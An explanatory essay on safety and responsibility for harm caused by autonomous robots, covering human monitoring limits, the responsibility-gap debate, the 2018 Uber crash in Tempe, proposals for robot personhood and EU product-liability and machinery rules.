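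People are also bad at watching for rare events. The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's summary of earlier experiments, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The post applies this to drivers who are expected to take over a self-driving car in an emergency. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising partly automated cars can wear down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the systems too much. An alarm can be used to detect rare events instead, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm failed.

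This problem gets worse as automation improves. Nurses would stay practised and alert if a patient lift needed their help every day, but if it needs help only once in three years, the nurse who answers may never have used the manual lowering control.

People are still useful as a safeguard because they can improvise, as emergency workers did when they moved stranded robotaxis during the blackout. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers too often treat variation in human performance as something to eliminate, although few of their own solutions would work without it. A hospital should therefore use sensors to monitor a lift that almost never fails, rather than ask a nurse to stand and watch it. The sensors should alert the nurse while there is still time to act, and every nurse should practise lowering a dummy by hand. The lift also needs a way to hold or lower the patient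 safely if nobody comes.

### Limiting harm from unknown causes

A designer who wants to eliminate falls from a patient lift has to foresee every way a patient could fall, and in an open setting there are endless possible causes. Limiting the harm from a fall requires much less foresight. If the robot carries patients 20 cm above a padded surface instead of 80 cm above the floor, someone who falls will land at about 2 m/s instead of 4 m/s, with a quarter of the energy. This is true whether the cause is a worn brake, a software bug, a slippery nightgown or something nobody has thought of.

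Burton and McDermid distinguish robustness, the ability to cope with foreseen events, from resilience, the ability to absorb unforeseen ones, and argue that complex systems need both. Low speeds, weak motors and short lifts help with resilience because they limit the damage from many causes. Releasing robots in stages limits the damage across a whole fleet, and Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies for automated cars and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

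Designers still have to foresee the kinds of harm, though not every cause. Padding, for example, doesn't help a patient whose neck is caught in a strap. But the ways a lift can injure someone are far fewer than the events that might lead to an injury, and experienced nurses could probably name most of those ways.

Some robots cannot work within such gentle limits. A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, and slowing down on a freeway may itself be dangerous. For these robots, the strongest available limit is often on where they may go, like California's freeway ban on Waymo.

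## Who is morally responsible when a robot does what nobody foresaw?

A care home uses robots to help its elderly residents stand up. The robots adapt their pressure and speed to each person's preferences. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and for no discernible reason the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists. The developers had worked with gerontologists and physical therapists to make the robot safe, and none of them foresaw anything like this.

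In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) uses this invented case, among others, to ask who is answerable for such a harm. Most people would say some human must be, but it is harder to say which human, and why, if everyone involved was careful.

The question is difficult because people are usually considered answerable only if they had control over what happened and either knew what they were doing or would have known if they had taken more care. These two conditions, control and knowledge, go back to Aristotle.

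### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when machines learn, there may be nobody who meets either condition for responsibility. An ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user because it sets out what the machine will do. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is, because candles are not supposed to explode.

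In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that learns from the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses an important meeting. The elevator learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach a minimum, but could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait. Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might still be responsible for failing to warn buyers.

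On this account, programmers have gradually lost control. They can find and correct any error in a program they wrote line by line, but they can only test how a trained neural network behaves. If the network keeps learning while in use, the test results go out of date.

The full argument has five steps:

1. People are answerable for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and enough knowledge of what might happen.
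2. Some robots act in ways that neither their makers nor their users can control or predict.
3. The robots are not answerable either.
4. So nobody is answerable for some of the harm that these robots do.
5. Yet somebody ought to be.

Few philosophers think that today's robots could be answerable, so most replies attack one of the other premises.

Matthias gives less support to the claim that somebody ought to be answerable. If a technician on Earth is steering a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and the rover falls into a hole, we blame nobody and society bears the cost. Anyone who wants to blame somebody when a learning robot injures Tom has to explain why that case is different.

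### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

The best explanation of why someone must be responsible comes from the ethics of war. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A human pilot who did this would commit a war crime. Sparrow argues that respect for enemies requires somebody to take responsibility for deciding to kill them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided and why.

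The programmers are answerable if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will make some choices they could not predict. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. It seems more natural to blame the commanding officer, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. But a shell does not select its target, and Sparrow thinks blaming the officer becomes less fair as the weapon chooses more for itself. It also makes no sense to blame the aircraft, because nobody can punish it.

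Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too young to be held responsible. Using an autonomous weapon would therefore be unfair either to the dead, if nobody is held responsible for killing them, or to an officer who is held responsible for something beyond their control. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

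Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question and ask instead whether autonomous weapons redistribute risk fairly. Care home residents might likewise reasonably prefer a robot that injures fewer people, even if nobody is responsible for some of the injuries. But Tom could still reasonably ask for an explanation, which a fair distribution of risk would not give him.

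### Foreseeing a kind of harm

People can be negligent about a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. A builder who leaves a hole in a pavement uncovered is negligent even without knowing who will fall into it. Similarly, the makers of a learning robot know that it will sometimes surprise them, so on this view they do not lack the knowledge needed to be answerable for what it does.

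It is hard to decide how specific designers' knowledge of a risk must be for them to be responsible for the harm. Every manufacturer knows that something may go wrong, and if that were enough, every accident would be somebody's fault. A more reasonable test is whether the designers could foresee the harm well enough to guard against it. Nobody could have predicted the effect of the lawnmower, but it is obvious that an adaptive robot that pulls people to their feet might one day pull too hard. A fixed limit on its force and speed would protect Tom whatever the cause.

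The developers were negligent if they left out that limit, but probably not if they set it on good medical advice and nobody could have known that Tom's joints were fragile. Porter focuses on harms that people failed to foresee despite taking reasonable care, and admits that it is far from clear what we should expect them to foresee with a new technology. Many harms that look unforeseeable at first are probably of a kind that people could have foreseen, which narrows the gap in responsibility but may not close it.

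### Answering for a task handed to a robot

Porter accepts that people may lack control and knowledge at the moment a robot causes harm, but rejects the premise that they must have both at that moment to be responsible. A drunk driver may be barely aware of hitting a child, yet we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink and drive.

The same reasoning applies to delegation. People who hand a task to a robot choose to give up control over how it is done. They start the task, put the robot in a person's place, and authorise it to act there. Porter argues that they are then morally responsible for the consequences, as if they had acted personally. This covers whoever puts the robot to work, the regulators who approve it, and the engineers who set its limits and confirm that it is ready. It does not cover a scientist whose discovery ends up in the robot's software but who had no part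 in the decision to use it.

All these people have to answer for the harm, but they may not deserve blame. They avoid blame if they meet three conditions:

- They were not negligent.
- Their assessment of the risk included moral considerations, such as whether the people exposed to it also benefit.
- The robot's purpose justified imposing the risk.

The care home might well pass, because the robots help residents stand and spare the staff exhausting work, and Tom gets some of the benefit as well as the risk. If it does, the manager and engineers would owe him a justification, but he would have no good reason to resent them.

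Another of Porter's cases is harder to accept. Jacinta is going to the supermarket in her self-driving car when a child runs into the road. The sensors at first miss the child among the striped shadows of the trees, and the car hits the child before Jacinta can take over. On Porter's account, she is blameworthy if she let the car drive only for her own convenience, even if she was not negligent.

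This seems too harsh. Jacinta would also put children at risk for convenience if she drove to the shop herself. If the car is a safer driver than she is, as Waymo's record suggests some automated cars are, she puts them at less risk by letting it drive. Porter points out that the risk is of a different kind, because a machine imposes it and people may have no chance to intervene. That is a good reason to demand more of the car's makers and regulators, but not to blame a passenger who chose the safer driver. Porter's account is more convincing about who must answer for a harm than about who deserves blame.

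### Accepting answerability in advance

Someone could also volunteer to answer for a robot. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for whatever a military robot does, which they called a "blank check". In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (2023), they extend the idea to all autonomous robots. Before switching one on, a person would publicly agree to answer for it, and if nobody agreed, the robot would stay off.

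This proposal bases responsibility on consent and does not require people to control or foresee what the robot does. Champagne and Tonkens contrast it with scapegoating, in which a crowd chooses someone to blame after the harm. They also expect it to act as a deterrent, since people who will have to answer for a robot have a strong reason to find out how dangerous it is.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that blame requires fault, and that people cannot put themselves at fault just by declaring that they accept blame. Champagne and Tonkens reply that someone who vouches for a robot is not a bystander, since the robot would never have acted otherwise. But vouching for a robot is not always a fault. A hospital director does nothing wrong by vouching for a well-tested patient lift that spares nurses from back injuries, even if it then hurts someone in a way that no reasonable precaution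 would have prevented.

The director's promise still gives the injured patient somebody who must explain what happened, arrange an investigation and try to put things right, even if the promise cannot make the director guilty.

The consent must also be freely given. A hospital could ask a junior nurse to sign for the lift at the start of every shift, and the nurse might sign for fear of losing the job. Champagne and Tonkens call it "framing" when other people make someone answerable in advance, and a signature obtained under pressure would come close to that.

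### Keeping meaningful control

Other philosophers want to prevent the responsibility gap. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" of an autonomous system. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The second, "tracing", requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that they are morally responsible for it.

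On this view, people can control a robot without predicting or steering every movement. For example, a patient lift that returns to the bed whenever the patient objects is responding to a reason that matters to the nurses, even if no nurse is touching the controls. But a nurse with a stop button does not have meaningful control if the lift can injure someone before the nurse can react.

Tom's robot failed the tracking condition when it kept pulling despite strong reasons to stop. Meaningful control therefore works better as a requirement for designers than as a way of finding the responsible person afterwards. But the requirement can make a robot slower. Sparrow notes that requiring human approval of every attack would avoid the problem with autonomous weapons for now, but expects armies to abandon the requirement as battles become too fast for human decisions. A care home is under less pressure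 to act quickly and can accept a slower robot.

### Is there really a gap?

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer doubt that robots create a responsibility gap. On their definition, a gap exists only when it is fitting to hold somebody to account for a harm, yet either nobody is a fitting target or those who are deserve less than the harm seems to call for. They argue that everyday moral thinking can already handle robots. People who took an unjustified risk can answer for taking it, and if nobody took one, the harm may simply be an accident. This challenges the premise that somebody ought to be answerable for every such harm.

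Daniel Tigard also denies that technology creates a special gap, but for a different reason. He treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices that includes blaming people, asking for reasons and correcting bad behaviour. Some of these can apply to machines. For example, engineers can correct a robot that has hurt someone without supposing that it feels guilty.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily lead to a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. The philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas, also writing in 2025, accepts that there is a gap but argues that AI raises no new kind of concern about responsibility, and that the gap is no reason to avoid using AI.

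These doubts are persuasive about blame, since a harm does not need a culprit. But people want more than a culprit. In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved cannot understand or explain to others what they and the system did.
- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from officials for decisions that involve AI.
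- **Active responsibility:** the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duties to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to carry them out.

Matthias's argument mainly concerns culpability. Whether or not anyone deserves blame for Tom's injury, the home may be unable to tell him why the robot hurt him, which leaves a gap in moral accountability. A flight recorder of the kind Winfield and Jirotka proposed for robots could help close that gap.

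### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated test vehicle. Uber's software was driving, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, so it was then roughly 110 m away from her. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked firmly, at 7 m/s², could have stopped in about 59 m.

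The software tracked Herzberg until the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues) explains that the software lost the information about her path each time it reclassified her. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that Uber's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

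The car's braking was also limited. Uber had deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. By the time Uber's software determined that a crash was imminent, avoiding it would have taken a stronger response than the design allowed. The design ruled out emergency braking just to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash, and Uber relied on the operator to step in.

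Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console until about a second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the authorities said that she was streaming the television show *The Voice* on a phone, but her lawyers said that she was reading a work messaging program on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat. The NTSB attributed the distraction to her personal phone and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

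Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against Uber but later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Nobody at Uber could have foreseen that Herzberg would cross that road that night, but people everywhere cross roads away from crosswalks. Uber also knew that its software was still in development and would sometimes fail, and it had replaced a crew of two with a single operator. People are bad at watching for rare failures, as Bainbridge had pointed out 35 years earlier. Uber was therefore negligent about familiar kinds of harm, and the crash is a poor example of the gap that Matthias described. Several people and organisations bore some responsibility, but prosecutors charged only one person.

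Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap also means tackling firms like Google and Apple.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how a human operator with limited control can take the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the accident at Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on operators who had been working with misleading instruments.

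The concept fits Vasquez only in part. She could probably have prevented Herzberg's death by watching the road, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had created conditions in which an operator was likely to stop paying attention. Her lawyer told the court that a crash with one employee in the car was "not a question of if but when", according to NHPR. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

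Calling someone's failure the probable cause of a death sounds like blame, although the NTSB states that it does not assign any. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes cause from blame by defining a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. By this definition, Vasquez's distraction was a cause, and the limits on braking and Herzberg's decision to cross very probably were too. How close each cause came to the impact does not determine who deserves the most blame.

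Experiments suggest that the public may blame the human too readily. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to divide blame for imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers, each either a human or a machine, shared control of the car. One drove and the other could intervene.

In some cases the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver intervened wrongly. Participants blamed the second driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. In other cases the main driver made a mistake and the second driver failed to correct it. When one driver was a human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less than when it alone had made a mistake.

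The Tempe crash was of this second sort, because the machine made a mistake and the human failed to correct it. Awad and colleagues warn that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that juries may therefore fail to push manufacturers towards safer designs. Judgements about short imaginary cases may not match what jurors decide after weeks of evidence. Still, the findings create a bad incentive by giving a company reason to expect that people will blame its software less when an operator was inattentive.

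### Mapping responsibility before an accident

Ryan and colleagues at the University of York want developers to work out who is responsible for what before anyone is hurt. Their method uses diagrams built from statements of the form "this actor is responsible, in this sense, for this occurrence". An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. The senses include having a task, causing something, being morally answerable and being legally liable. An AI system can have a task and cause harm, but the method never treats it as answerable.

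The developers first draw a map of who is supposed to do what. They then go through the tasks and ask what would follow if each one were late, missing or insufficient. Ryan and colleagues demonstrate the method on the Tempe crash:

| Actor | Task or duty before the crash | What went wrong | Responsibility after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Warn of a collision | The warning came late | Causal only |
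| Safety driver | Watch for collisions and intervene | She watched too little and intervened too late | Answerable, and criminally liable for endangerment |
| Uber | Assess risks, monitor the driver's attention and maintain a safety culture | The risk assessment and monitoring were insufficient | Answerable as an institution |
| Pedestrian | Follow the rules of the road | She crossed outside a crosswalk | Causal, though she would have been answerable had she survived |

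The map shows how earlier failures increased the burden on the driver. Poor risk assessment led to poor software, which warned her late, while Uber did too little to keep her alert. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for the output of a system they did not create and may not understand well enough to correct. An operator who saw such a map before starting work would at least know the liability they were accepting.

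Ryan and colleagues, like Porter, hold that people can be answerable without deserving blame. They chose this sense of responsibility partly because safety engineers need people to report mistakes without fear. Some Uber employees, for example, might explain that they had worked under heavy pressure and that the company had discouraged them from raising concerns.

One weakness of the map is that it treats Uber as a single actor. The accident report did not identify who made each decision, so the map cannot show which managers should answer for which decisions. Philosophers call it the "problem of many hands" when so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. A company drawing the map for its own robot could put a name beside each task, if it were willing.

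Ryan and colleagues drew the Tempe map with hindsight. In their other example, they anticipate problems with software that predicts whether patients with diabetes will develop further illnesses. Records from poorer patients have more missing data, so the predictions may be worse for them. The map traces this problem through the clinics that keep the records and the developers who train the software, and the revised version adds tasks to reduce its effect. This is better evidence that the method could prevent harm, although the failures are still hypothetical.

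A map of responsibilities for a robotic patient lift might begin with the engineer who sets the force limit, the manager who approves software updates and the nurse who has to reach the bedside within two minutes. If a cut in night staff later made two minutes unrealistic, the nurse would still have the task, but the manager who made the cut would have to change the task, restore the staff or stop using the lift at night. If the manager did nothing and a patient came to harm while waiting, the map would make it much harder to blame only the nurse.

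## Could a robot itself be held responsible, and whom does the law hold liable?

In their maps, Ryan and colleagues never treat an AI system as answerable for harm, and most philosophers would agree that today's robots are not. Philosophers disagree about whether a better robot could be answerable, and what it would have to be like. Injured patients cannot wait for compensation until that is settled, so lawmakers have mostly avoided the question and looked for a person or company to pay.

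### Intention and the origin of a robot's values

On the classical view, blame makes sense only for someone who acted intentionally, understood that the act was wrong and can respond to being blamed. A nurse who is blamed for carelessly dropping a patient can regret it and resolve to take more care, but blaming a patient lift has no effect on it.

In 2006, the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that computer systems are "moral entities" but not moral agents. In her view, they are not morally neutral, because their designers build purposes into them, but they are not agents, because they do not freely form intentions to act.

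In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even a robot that was conscious, had emotions and critically examined its own values might not be responsible, because engineers gave it those values. They grant the robot these abilities for the sake of argument because arguments against robot responsibility often rest on an ability that robots lack, such as consciousness or emotion, and roboticists can always reply that they will build it into the next model.

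They support this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann loves philosophy and happily works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and cares more about many other things. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous, although the two women are now psychologically alike in every relevant way.

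According to Hakli and Mäkelä, a robot is in Beth's position. Even a robot that learns needs an initial goal, such as a score to maximise, or it would do nothing. Engineers choose that goal, and the robot cannot give it up. By contrast, the son of a tyrannical soldier might absorb his father's values and become a mercenary, but later reject those values and campaign for peace.

One objection is that genes and upbringing program people too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that responsibility depends on how people come to have their values. A value undermines responsibility if people cannot get rid of it and did not arrange to have it. But babies do not choose their fear of pain or their need for company, and few adults could get rid of either. Hakli and Mäkelä also accept that a compelled value need not come from a person, so pointing out that evolution is not an engineer would not help them. Their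 argument works well when applied to a patient lift with a fixed goal, but it is weaker for a robot that starts with a few general drives and revises almost everything else, as people do.

### Responsibility as a way of correcting behaviour

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a test for moral agency that does not depend on an agent's inner life. A system counts as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules it follows in doing so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Such a system can be "accountable", meaning the source of the good or evil, without being responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, even if it has no idea of duty. If a machine does evil, people can modify, disconnect or delete it.

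This kind of accountability is much weaker than answerability, since a deleted program cannot justify itself. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü build on the proposal in their account of functional responsibility. They note that we attribute intentions to other people by watching what they do, because we cannot see into their minds. Engineers can inspect a computer's workings far more closely than we can inspect another person's mind.

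They also reject the objection that robots cannot be responsible because nobody can punish them. They argue that punishment is not a goal in itself, and that reprogramming a machine solves the problem if it makes the system safe. They suggest that engineers could also give a robot some equivalent of remorse to keep it from repeating a serious mistake.

This argument is persuasive about preventing harm. If a lift drops a patient because its software misreads a force sensor, engineers can correct every lift of that model, whereas disciplining a nurse affects mainly that nurse. But people also want punishment to acknowledge a wrong. The patient's family may want whoever took a careless risk to admit it, and a software update does not give them that. The problem of many hands is a good reason to hold several people responsible, but it does not show that the machine should be held responsible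 too.

### Robots that respond to criticism

The philosopher Zac Cogley goes further in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, arguing that some future robots could deserve blame. The argument runs as follows:

1. People are hard to predict, so a robot that works among them cannot rely on fixed rules and has to learn from experience.
2. People learn how to behave in new situations partly from other people's criticism, and a robot would need to do the same.
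3. It would therefore need "machine guilt", a state that represents an action as wrong, records how serious the wrong was, and makes the robot revise its view of such actions. This state need not be painful.
4. Part of the purpose of blame is to get wrongdoers to recognise and acknowledge what they did. A robot with machine guilt could do that, so it could deserve blame.

Cogley's main example is Sparrow's case of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Sparrow held that a machine which cannot suffer is not a proper target of punishment, and that sending machines that can suffer into battle would defeat the purpose of using them. Cogley replies that people may need the pain of guilt to learn, but a robot could learn without it. An army could disable the aircraft to express condemnation, and engineers could design robots to learn from such treatment. If we still want to see the wrongdoer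 in pain, Cogley thinks we should question that desire.

The weak point is the step from responding to blame to deserving it. An email filter also changes its behaviour when a user marks a message as junk, yet nobody thinks it deserves blame. Cogley could answer that the filter does not represent its mistake as a moral wrong. But a robot could store the label "wrong" without understanding what makes dropping a patient wrong, and the classical view requires that understanding.

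Even if the argument succeeds, it is doubtful that a hospital should want such a robot. A lift that learns from criticism will also learn from unfair criticism, so if hurried nurses keep complaining that it is slow, it may learn to move patients too fast. A verified cap on its speed would limit the harm, but engineers would still have to check what the lift had learned. Cogley concedes that designers could skip punishment and simply tell the robot that it had done wrong.

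Robots also differ from people in that many of them can run the same program. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, asks whether the law would treat each running copy as a separate subject or all the copies as one. If one of 10,000 identical lifts drops somebody because of a bug, disabling that lift leaves the bug in the other 9,999. Fixing all of them treats the fall as the result of a design mistake, for which the engineers may be held responsible.

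### Does blaming a robot protect people?

People may be willing to blame a robot. Cogley describes a 2012 experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues in which participants had to find seven items in a room. The game was easy enough for everyone to succeed, but a robot called Robovie always insisted they had found only five. Many participants argued with it. Afterwards, 65 per cent held Robovie at least partly accountable, whereas none said they would hold a vending machine accountable.

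The experimenters were controlling Robovie from out of sight, so participants had blamed a machine for a decision that people had made. Critics fear the same will happen after real accidents. But only a game was at stake, and participants might have blamed the experimenters just as much if they had known who was controlling the robot.

Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü insist that engineers remain responsible. They cite draft rules from a group led by the computer scientist Keith Miller, which make the people who design, develop or deploy a computing system morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. Several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, as two burglars can both be fully to blame for a burglary. But a company facing a lawsuit has a strong reason to present responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. If investigators had held the software responsible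 in the Tempe crash, Uber could have blamed the software as well as Vasquez.

Calling a lift "responsible" for moving patients does little harm if everyone understands that the word describes its task. But blaming the lift in an accident report could do harm, because investigators might stop before asking who set its limits.

### The proposal for electronic persons

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider a new legal status for robots. Under this idea, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The request was not a law, and the Parliament also listed other options, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

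A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies are legal persons, so a robot would not have to be conscious or morally responsible to become one, known as an "electronic person". If a robotic lift had this status, a patient it injured would sue the lift, which would pay from a fund or an insurance policy.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published the best-known objections later that year. They accepted that legislators could make a robot a legal person, but argued that doing so would be morally unnecessary and legally troublesome. People could use robots to shield themselves from liability, and anyone a robot harmed might have no effective way to hold it to account.

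Suppose a manufacturer gives each lift a fund of €50,000 and a fall causes €400,000 of harm. If the patient can sue only the lift, the manufacturer loses €50,000 and the patient is left €350,000 short. Limited companies also protect their owners' money, but courts can punish a company's managers for crimes. A lift has no managers, and the threat of punishment cannot deter the lift itself.

Supporters could answer that the law should require enough insurance to cover any likely injury. That would protect patients, but it does not require the robot to be a legal person. Many countries already make drivers insure their cars without treating the cars as legal persons. Asaro also doubts that treating robots as fictitious persons, like corporations, would solve the problem.

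In April 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the proposal for electronic personhood, and in 2019 an expert group advising the Commission found the new status unnecessary. In October 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and no EU law provides for it.

### The new rules on defective products

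Because a robot cannot be sued, an injured person has to claim against people or companies, which can be difficult if the claimant must prove carelessness. Asaro explains that courts usually ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and this is hard to show when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. One alternative is strict liability, which makes the keeper of a tiger pay for any harm it does. Asaro warns that such open-ended liability could deter companies from making useful robots.

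The EU has chosen something in between. Under its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people for injuries that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. The directive covers products that first go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and its 1985 predecessor still covers older ones.

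The European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly counts software as a product. It requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, and whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so. Its recitals, which explain its purpose, add that a product may be defective if it relies on the internet and becomes unsafe when it loses its connection. A patient lift that left someone in the air whenever the ward's network failed could therefore be defective, and the manufacturer could not escape liability just by printing a warning.

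Manufacturers can ordinarily avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software within their control, including updates, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still update a lift's software counts as controlling it. The recitals apply the same principle to machine-learning algorithms.

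Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions holds:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

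If the technology still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. According to the European Union's recitals, claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from this rule. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. Such delays matter because a directive generally binds companies only through national law.

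### Unforeseen or undiscoverable?

Manufacturers can still avoid liability for a robot's surprising behaviour if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect behind it. The European Union's recitals set the standard by the most advanced knowledge available, so a company cannot use this defence merely by proving that its own engineers did not know about the defect.

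The maker of the robot that injured Tom, the care home resident, might argue that nobody could have discovered how it would react to him and a lawnmower. But the recitals also state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Courts use recitals to interpret a directive, but recitals cannot override its articles. Courts will therefore have to reconcile the two statements.

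The strength of the maker's defence will depend largely on how a court describes the defect. As with negligence, the maker's case is much weaker if the defect is the lack of a fixed limit on force. That description seems better, because the missing limit made the product unsafe. The defence is better suited to cases such as a padding material that turns out to cause a disease unknown when the lift was made.

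The result may also vary between countries. The directive allows governments to keep existing laws that remove this defence, or to remove it for particular kinds of product when the public interest justifies it. A country could therefore make manufacturers of care robots liable even for undiscoverable defects.

### Machines that go on learning

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, aims to prevent injuries rather than compensate people for them. It will replace the current directive on 20 January 2027 and, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, covers software, autonomous systems and AI. The regulation uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for machines whose behaviour or logic can change.

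Manufacturers must consider foreseeable hazards from the changes they intend such a machine to undergo. Its control system must keep it within its defined task and space, and the machine must be correctable at all times. A patient lift's software, for example, might be allowed to learn which speed a patient finds comfortable but not to change the maximum speed. An independent body must also assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions.

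Software-based safety systems in these machines must record data about their safety decisions, and manufacturers must keep the data for a year. Under the regulation, these records are for authorities checking compliance, so an injured patient has no direct right to them. But if a lift lacks recording equipment that the law requires, a court must presume the lift was defective. The two laws therefore give manufacturers a financial reason to install something like the flight recorder that Winfield and Jirotka proposed.

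A lift that legally counts as a medical device comes mainly under separate medical rules, though some machinery requirements can still apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose requirements for high-risk systems apply directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* attributes the change to possible overlap between the AI Act and the machinery rules.

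Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, note that the Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the machinery rules. They fear for workers such as a forklift driver whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. Ståhl and Romani are trade union officials with an interest in stronger rules, but they are right about the delay. The Machinery Regulation's own requirements for self-evolving machines will still apply from January 2027.

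### The withdrawn law on fault

An injured person may also want to sue a robot's user, such as a hospital that kept too few nurses on duty. The product directive generally doesn't allow claims against users, but national negligence laws do. Under those laws, claimants usually have to prove that the user's carelessness caused the harm.

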